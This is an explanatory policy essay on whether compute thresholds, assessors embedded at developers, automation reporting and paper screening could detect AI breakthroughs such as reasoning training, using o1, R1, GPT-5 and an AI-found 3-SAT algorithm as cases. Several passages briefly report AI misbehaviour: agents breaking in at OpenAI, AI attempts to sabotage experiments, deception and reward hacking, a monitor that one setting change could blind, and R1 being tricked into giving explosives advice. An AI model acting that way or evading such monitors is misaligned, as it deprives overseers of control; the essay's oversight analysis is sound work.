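| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Total training (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
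|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Probably under 4 × 10^24 | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 10^23 | 3 to 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | About 10^26 | About 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

When OpenAI announced o1, the only threshold in force was the US order's 10^26 FLOP, and o1 probably fell short of it by a factor of 2.5. The EU's threshold would have covered o1, but the EU's duties for developers didn't begin until August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025 and was below both thresholds.

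Even the EU's threshold would not have revealed the new method. GPT-4o's training compute was already about four times the threshold, and the reasoning training added less than a tenth to the total. The Commission would have known that OpenAI had a large model and could have examined it, but the FLOP count would have been much the same without the breakthrough.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have banned the pre-training of V3, the base model DeepSeek used for R1. But turning V3 into R1 took only about 10^23 FLOP, which is the treaty's limit for further training of an existing model.

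### A large gain for little training

In its critique of compute-based policies, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

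Epoch AI also estimated the compute-equivalent gain. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and models, the gain was around tenfold, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. That is plausibly more than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests.

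Epoch AI inferred from the Claude models that reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed roughly a factor of three. The estimate also relies on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and about 10% of the tests showed no real improvement. For example, reasoning helped very little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

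Even a tenfold gain can let a more capable model stay below a compute threshold. If R1 gained as much as OpenAI's models did, it would perform on mathematics and science tests like an ordinary model trained with 3 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would exceed the EU's threshold, but R1 stayed below it.

Lowering the threshold might not be enough. Epoch AI argues that regulators could have kept up with better pre-training by updating the threshold periodically, but developers now improve models in several ways whose effects nobody can reliably add together. For instance, the compute used to train reward models affects the result of reinforcement learning, but the EU lets developers leave it out of their compute totals. Epoch AI still suggests keeping thresholds, because it expects new capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute. It would combine thresholds with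 capability tests and with rules for applications or whole organisations.

### GPT-5 and the missing increase

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, was a further problem for using compute to identify the most capable system. OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with about a hundred times as much compute as the last. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

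Epoch AI uses rough figures to illustrate how much compute the new reasoning methods could save. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that followed. With the new methods, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training. At $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation, total training compute would fall from about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to 8 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. These figures aren't estimates for GPT-5 itself.

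OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, problems to train on or spare computing for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. A regulator who looked only at the final run would have seen a decrease and missed the rise in the company's overall spending.

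GPT-5 was not the only leading model to use less compute than expected. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models were above the EU's threshold but below the three states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The defence that most reasoning models were large enough to be covered anyway is therefore fairly good for the EU's threshold but poor for the states' threshold.

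### More computing after training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more concerned about the computing that people use after training is over. He proposed a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For example, under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Without any further training, a model below every threshold in force would reach the level of one well above them all.

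This would be too expensive for every question, but someone who wanted to do harm might need only a few very good answers. If the model has 90 billion parameters and usually writes 1,000 tokens, an answer that used 10,000 times the usual computing would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. One H100 could do that in about an hour at half of its peak speed, though generating text is usually less efficient. Regulators are unlikely to notice so little computing.

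The main weakness in this argument is that extra inference eventually stops helping. A model can try a problem thousands of times and still fail if it lacks the necessary knowledge or can't recognise a correct answer. Ord acknowledges these plateaus, but points out that companies are finding ways past them. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

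Ord first warned that inference scaling threatened to break training-compute thresholds. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), he wrote only that it complicates them. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. This argument is convincing about which system will be the most capable, but it doesn't cover a smaller model that is already capable enough to be dangerous.

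A threshold for inference compute would be awkward because it would depend on how someone uses a model, not just on the model. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of about 10^24 FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would have covered both R1 and o1. But dozens of models were already above that level in mid-2025, and regulators would have to find out which of them could reason this way. They also couldn't have written the rule before they knew about the method.

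Companies can also use long reasoning in training. A model might use a lot of compute to produce better answers than it normally could, and the company could then train a new model to give similar answers quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero repeated a process like this to become far better at Go than any person. Ord says it isn't clear that this would work for language models. If it did, a company could greatly improve an unreleased model, and outsiders might not know.

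### How quickly others reproduced the method

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, while o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek reported both results. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of o1's training compute is right, R1 took about a tenth as much.

Four months somewhat overstates DeepSeek's speed, because it had been developing its training algorithm and efficient base models during 2024. It also used an earlier version of R1 to help train V3, which came out in December, so it must have had a working reasoning model by then. But this early start makes the problem worse for regulators, because another company was already well on the way to using the method by the time OpenAI released o1 and showed that it worked.

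R1 also gave other developers a much easier way to build reasoning models. DeepSeek published the parameters under a licence that let anyone build on the model and train on its outputs, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* explains. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with R1's answers, to train smaller models that other companies had published. One of these, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 63.6% for o1-mini.

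The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That would cost around $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation, and 16 H100s could do it in about a week. The draft treaty would allow 50 times as much compute for further training.

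Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed even less reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this training took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much compute as all the experiments in the original transformer paper. Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, so most of its ability may have come from those examples.

These copies have limits. The smallest of DeepSeek's models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME. Epoch AI warns that models trained on another model's answers may do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere, and developers probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning for good reasoning on a wide range of tasks. Developers also can't make these copies until someone has trained a good base model and a good reasoning model.

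Even so, regulators who relied on the scale-up as a warning would have had very little time. In the earlier example, based on Pilz and colleagues, a small developer needed three or four years to catch up with a large one. Here, anyone could download a comparable model after four months. An inspector inside OpenAI could have learned of the project in 2023, which would have given regulators another 9 to 20 months.

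The short interval did no obvious harm, because neither model could cause a catastrophe. But Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous advice, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes the plans more practical. If a future method produced a much more dangerous ability and spread as quickly, four months would be very little time to prepare defences.

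### Reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training

The leading companies soon began using far more compute for reasoning training. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

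By July 2025, xAI had reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training it. Ord puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times what R1 needed. Post-training on that scale reaches the three states' threshold by itself. A developer that did the same in 2026 would have to report the model in California, even if the base model were small.

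So thresholds can detect reasoning training when developers do enough of it. In this case, that happened about ten months after o1 and six months after R1, when the method was already public. Earlier training that used little compute had also produced some of the largest gains. Grok 4 didn't seem much better despite its extra post-training, and Ord thinks this may be because reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient at that scale.

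Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would take up most of the training budget and total training compute had been growing only four- or fivefold a year. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI also predicted OpenAI would probably train it with more compute than GPT-4.5. If these forecasts are right, the dip in training compute was temporary, and the best models of 2026 should be well above the thresholds.

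Smaller developers may remain below compute thresholds. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought that training on a leading model's outputs could reduce the compute needed for similar broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The leading companies could make copying harder by restricting their best models to internal use or selected customers, but regulators and the public would then see less of what those models can do.

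## What monitoring of research could detect

Governments could monitor AI research without banning any of it. They could keep registers of chips, collect reports from cloud companies, protect whistleblowers, place assessors inside developers, ask developers how much of their research is now done by AI systems, or read published research.

The transformer experiment is a good test case for these methods because its history is well known. Google's longest run took only a few days on a single machine with eight P100 chips.

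| Source of information | What it would have shown | Who would have seen it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chip clusters | That Google owned a lot of chips | A government agency | Low for large sites, very high for single machines |
| Cloud reports | At most, one machine busy for some days | The cloud company and the agency | Customers' privacy |
| Whistleblower protection | Nothing, because nobody thought the work was dangerous | A regulator | Low |
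| Assessors inside the company | The results, if their job covered research | A handful of people | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Reports on automated research | Almost nothing, because people did the work | The company, perhaps a regulator | Moderate |
| Published papers | The whole method, with its results | Anyone | Readers' time and many false alarms |

### Chips, cloud bills and informants

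Registers work best where many chips are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are Chinese, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. A register in 2017 would have listed Google's chips, but an official reading it would not have learned that one team was using eight of them for something new.

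Extending monitoring to single machines wouldn't help much. Eight P100s draw about three kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Even a cluster that draws thirty times as much is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary businesses by its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude gaming cards from their analysis, although AlexNet needed only two of them and Byrnes thinks one might be enough for the next paradigm.

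Cloud companies know more, because their billing records show who rented which chips and for how long, and they could report this at almost no extra cost. But the transformer's longest training run would have cost only about $1,000 at cloud rental prices, and there was no outside customer to bill because the team worked at Google. To find out what a customer was testing, a cloud company would have to read the customer's code, which few customers would accept. Billing reports are much better suited to detecting the later scale-up of a breakthrough than its first demonstration.

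People inside the company know what the chips are used for. Whistleblower protection costs little to provide, but it helps only if someone thinks there is something to report. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents when they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. A better translation system is neither, and its inventors wouldn't have been among the staff covered.

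There may have been one early warning of this kind. Reuters (2023) reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a discovery called Q-Star. The Verge's source disputed that the board received such a letter. Q-Star was reportedly a forerunner of OpenAI's reasoning models, and the public heard of it about ten months before o1's release. But outsiders learned little more than that a model could solve school-level mathematics problems, which wasn't enough to tell how important the method would become.

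### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An independent evaluator working inside a developer could see the research results directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026.

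Anthropic's arrangement looks like the broader of the two. A team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has started to get employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as outside assessment of the company's "models and safety practices". Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend).

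Dario Amodei's original pledge went further into research. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as wanting assessors to examine the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A new training method becomes part of a pipeline once the company adopts it, so METR could plausibly learn of one when the company scales it up. But METR would mainly check whether the method made models less safe, and might pay little attention to one that only made them much more capable.

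Even then, the public might not hear of it. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but according to Sizov it can make METR remove certain kinds of information, including details of its models' architectures. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was removed. If someone at Anthropic invented an architecture as important as the transformer, six outsiders might know about it but be unable to describe it to anyone else.

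OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

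Apollo Research's work is probably the closest to research on new methods. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. One of the team's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. To answer it, the team will presumably need to know how OpenAI trains its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay spent reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task).

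The stated scope at both companies is models, safeguards, and training methods that affect alignment. Neither company has asked assessors to follow research projects or report promising new methods.

Critics think OpenAI's arrangement is too limited even for its stated purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't fulfil that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. The agreed scope matters more for catching breakthroughs than the number of assessors, because assessors can't ask about a project they don't know exists.

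Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors first examine how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and whether their models are aligned. They say assessments could be extended to training practices, but warn that this would require working closely with the whole team that makes models more capable. They also suggest keeping assessors physically away from unrelated work, which protects trade secrets but also prevents assessors from learning about new methods through informal conversation.

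Even with a much wider scope, a small team couldn't follow thousands of experiments. In METR's first pilot at Anthropic, in March 2026, one person spent three weeks testing just part of the system that monitors internal agents. It would probably be more useful for assessors to attend the meetings where a company decides which small-scale results to test at larger scale. By then the company's own researchers have done most of the sorting, and the assessor can ask why they chose a particular method.

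### Reports on automated research

Developers could also report how much of their research AI systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this automation and its effects. They include surveys of researchers, the share of research spending that goes to computing, how a company divides its computing among activities, and incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage experiments.

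Most of these measures would have shown nothing unusual in 2017, but compute efficiency might have. It records how much less compute a company needs to reach a given test score than it did a year earlier. Google could have reported a large gain in translation after the transformer, since the figures in the original paper imply a 20- to 50-fold saving over a rival system. However, the measure doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs, and it comes too late if a company calculates it only once a year.

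Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could make such figures less sensitive by reporting them as an industry-wide average, but this would largely hide a breakthrough at a single company. Suppose four of five companies improve threefold in a year and the fifth finds a method that gives it a tenfold gain. The geometric mean, the natural average for multiples, would be about 3.8, compared with 3 if the fifth company had matched the others, and a regulator could easily mistake that for an ordinary good year.

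Another of their measures could reveal more, though that isn't its main purpose. They want companies to record how AI systems contribute to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to scale up a training run or how to divide computing among teams. If a company attached the questions to the approval form it already uses for large runs, the regulator would have a record of every scale-up decision from before the run started. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy, and they recommend that governments build confidential systems to receive it.

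Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures on automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists measures such as individual contributors' productivity, the speed of experiments and how often people have to step in. But it points out that neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits, so a regulator could see the numbers rise for years without knowing when to act.

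Outsiders can check some of what the companies say. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with that much access could also ask about new training methods, if the developer agreed.

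### Recognising an important result

The transformer paper was free to read from June 2017, so a regulator could easily have found it. But the regulator would also have had to recognize that it mattered more than the other papers that appeared that month.

There are now far more papers to choose from. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that researchers sent 42,152 papers to the preprint server arXiv in October, a record at the time. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 44 people working full-time for a month. Many of the papers aren't about AI, but a regulator couldn't safely skip all of those if the next paradigm might come from neuroscience or an obscure branch of mathematics.

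Software could screen the papers first, but breakthroughs are so rare that even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds. At October's rate, the server would receive about 500,000 papers a year. Suppose three of them introduce a method as important as the transformer, and the software catches all three while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. The regulator would still have to investigate about 5,000 false alarms, or nearly 1,700 for each real breakthrough.

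Experts may not be much help with the last step. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) studied papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Higher reviewer scores went with more citations seven years later among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Reviewers like these could shorten a regulator's list, but they probably couldn't identify a breakthrough like the transformer among the papers that remained.

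AI systems don't yet seem to be better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test used safety proposals rather than capability results, and even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with the experts, who might be wrong about what will matter.

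A judge who picks the better of two papers 60% of the time would rarely find the best paper in a large set through a knockout tournament. With 1,024 papers, the best one has to win ten rounds, and the probability of that is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If the judge were right 77% of the time, the probability would be about 7%. This illustration is pessimistic, because a real breakthrough might stand out more than the typical winner of a pair, and several judges would do better than one.

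Models do better at the narrower task of predicting which of two research ideas will score higher on benchmarks. In work by Wen and others (2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems sometimes beat human experts at this. Such predictions could help a regulator guess whether a method will work, but many methods that work never become important.

Watching what other researchers do with a paper seems more promising than judging it directly. A regulator who waited for a second leading laboratory to build on the transformer would have noticed it in June 2018, when OpenAI published GPT, 12 months after the transformer itself was published. A compute threshold set at a tenth of the year's largest training run would have caught it 15 months later than that, and GPT-3 came almost two years after GPT. The regulator would also have had far fewer false alarms, because most papers never get that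 kind of follow-up.

Monitoring research only works while developers publish. OpenAI developed its reasoning models without publishing the method, so a regulator would have had no citations to count.

### Discoveries made by AI

Some new results now begin with an AI model. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT on 16 October 2026, with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Many results in computer science had depended on the assumption that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

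This advance is in theoretical computer science, not AI training, but developers can use the same kind of model to research training methods. Most of the monitoring described above would miss a discovery made that way. In this case, the model was already trained, so its search used inference compute, which is not covered by any training threshold. The chips were presumably at sites a register would already list. Interviews with Anthropic's researchers would not have revealed the discovery until one of them had read the output.

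Outsiders learned of the result when the companies chose to publish. OpenAI released its own AI-made proof on 26 October, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). If the result had been a dangerous training method, regulators would have had almost no time to act after publication.

A training method would be harder to confirm than a proof, because a computer can check a proof step by step, but somebody has to train models to find out whether a new method works. Those tests would use research compute, and a developer that reported how it divided its computing might show a small increase in the research share. But tests as small as the transformer's would be too small to notice in a total the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

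AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect. They leave detailed logs of their work, often including their written reasoning. Chan and colleagues note that developers can also monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. An assessor with access to the logs could in principle find a discovery on the day a model made it.

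Developers use monitors to detect harmful behaviour, not new ideas, and their monitoring is far from complete. During the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's system misclassify its agents' activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues also describe how METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by its agents. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

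A monitor for discoveries would also have to distinguish the important ones from the rest. If the best models still do little better than guessing when they compare research proposals, a system that searches millions of pages of logs for the next paradigm will either miss it or flag it along with many false alarms. Monitoring would work best for results that can be checked directly, such as a proof or a large, measured drop in the compute needed for a standard task.

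### Secrets, staff and academic freedom

Developers will probably object mainly to the risk to their trade secrets. Anthropic considers some information, such as compute and training details, too commercially sensitive to publish. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on company machines that log what they do, taking no copies away and waiting before joining a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues think that with strong enough rules, assessors might pose less risk in some respects than ordinary employees, who can often move straight to a rival.

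Attackers also target assessors' organisations. METR reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they got no sensitive information. As assessors learn more about unreleased methods, attackers will have more reason to try again.

A government register of promising ideas would be a much more valuable target for theft. A thief could avoid repeating billions of dollars' worth of failed experiments that several companies had run. Even a vague entry might be valuable, because a rival that learned that a certain kind of training had produced a tenfold gain would know what to investigate.

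Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the details out of the register. An entry might give only the company, the date and the size of the gain, while officials read the rest on the company's own computers. Lawyers in American patent cases already inspect source code this way. But a judge can still order an investigator to hand over records. Capital One had to produce a consultant's report on its data breach after such an order.

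Finding enough qualified people may be harder than protecting the secrets. Few organisations can do embedded assessments, and staff who do them aren't available for other safety work. Money may not be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track how far AI is improving itself. But Gyges considers METR too small to check Anthropic and too close to Anthropic's staff, and says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Officials reading papers would need experts too. If each of the 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example took half a day to check, the work would occupy about 11 specialists for a year, and they could earn far more at the companies.

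Reading published papers does the least harm to academic freedom, since nobody has to ask permission to do research or publish it. That could change if a flag led to interviews, delays or pressure not to release code. Researchers with unusual ideas would keep them quiet or move to a company, and the regulator would lose the only source that would have shown it the whole transformer experiment. After flagging papers, the regulator would therefore have to leave nearly all the researchers alone, and perhaps only ask the few others to explain their work.
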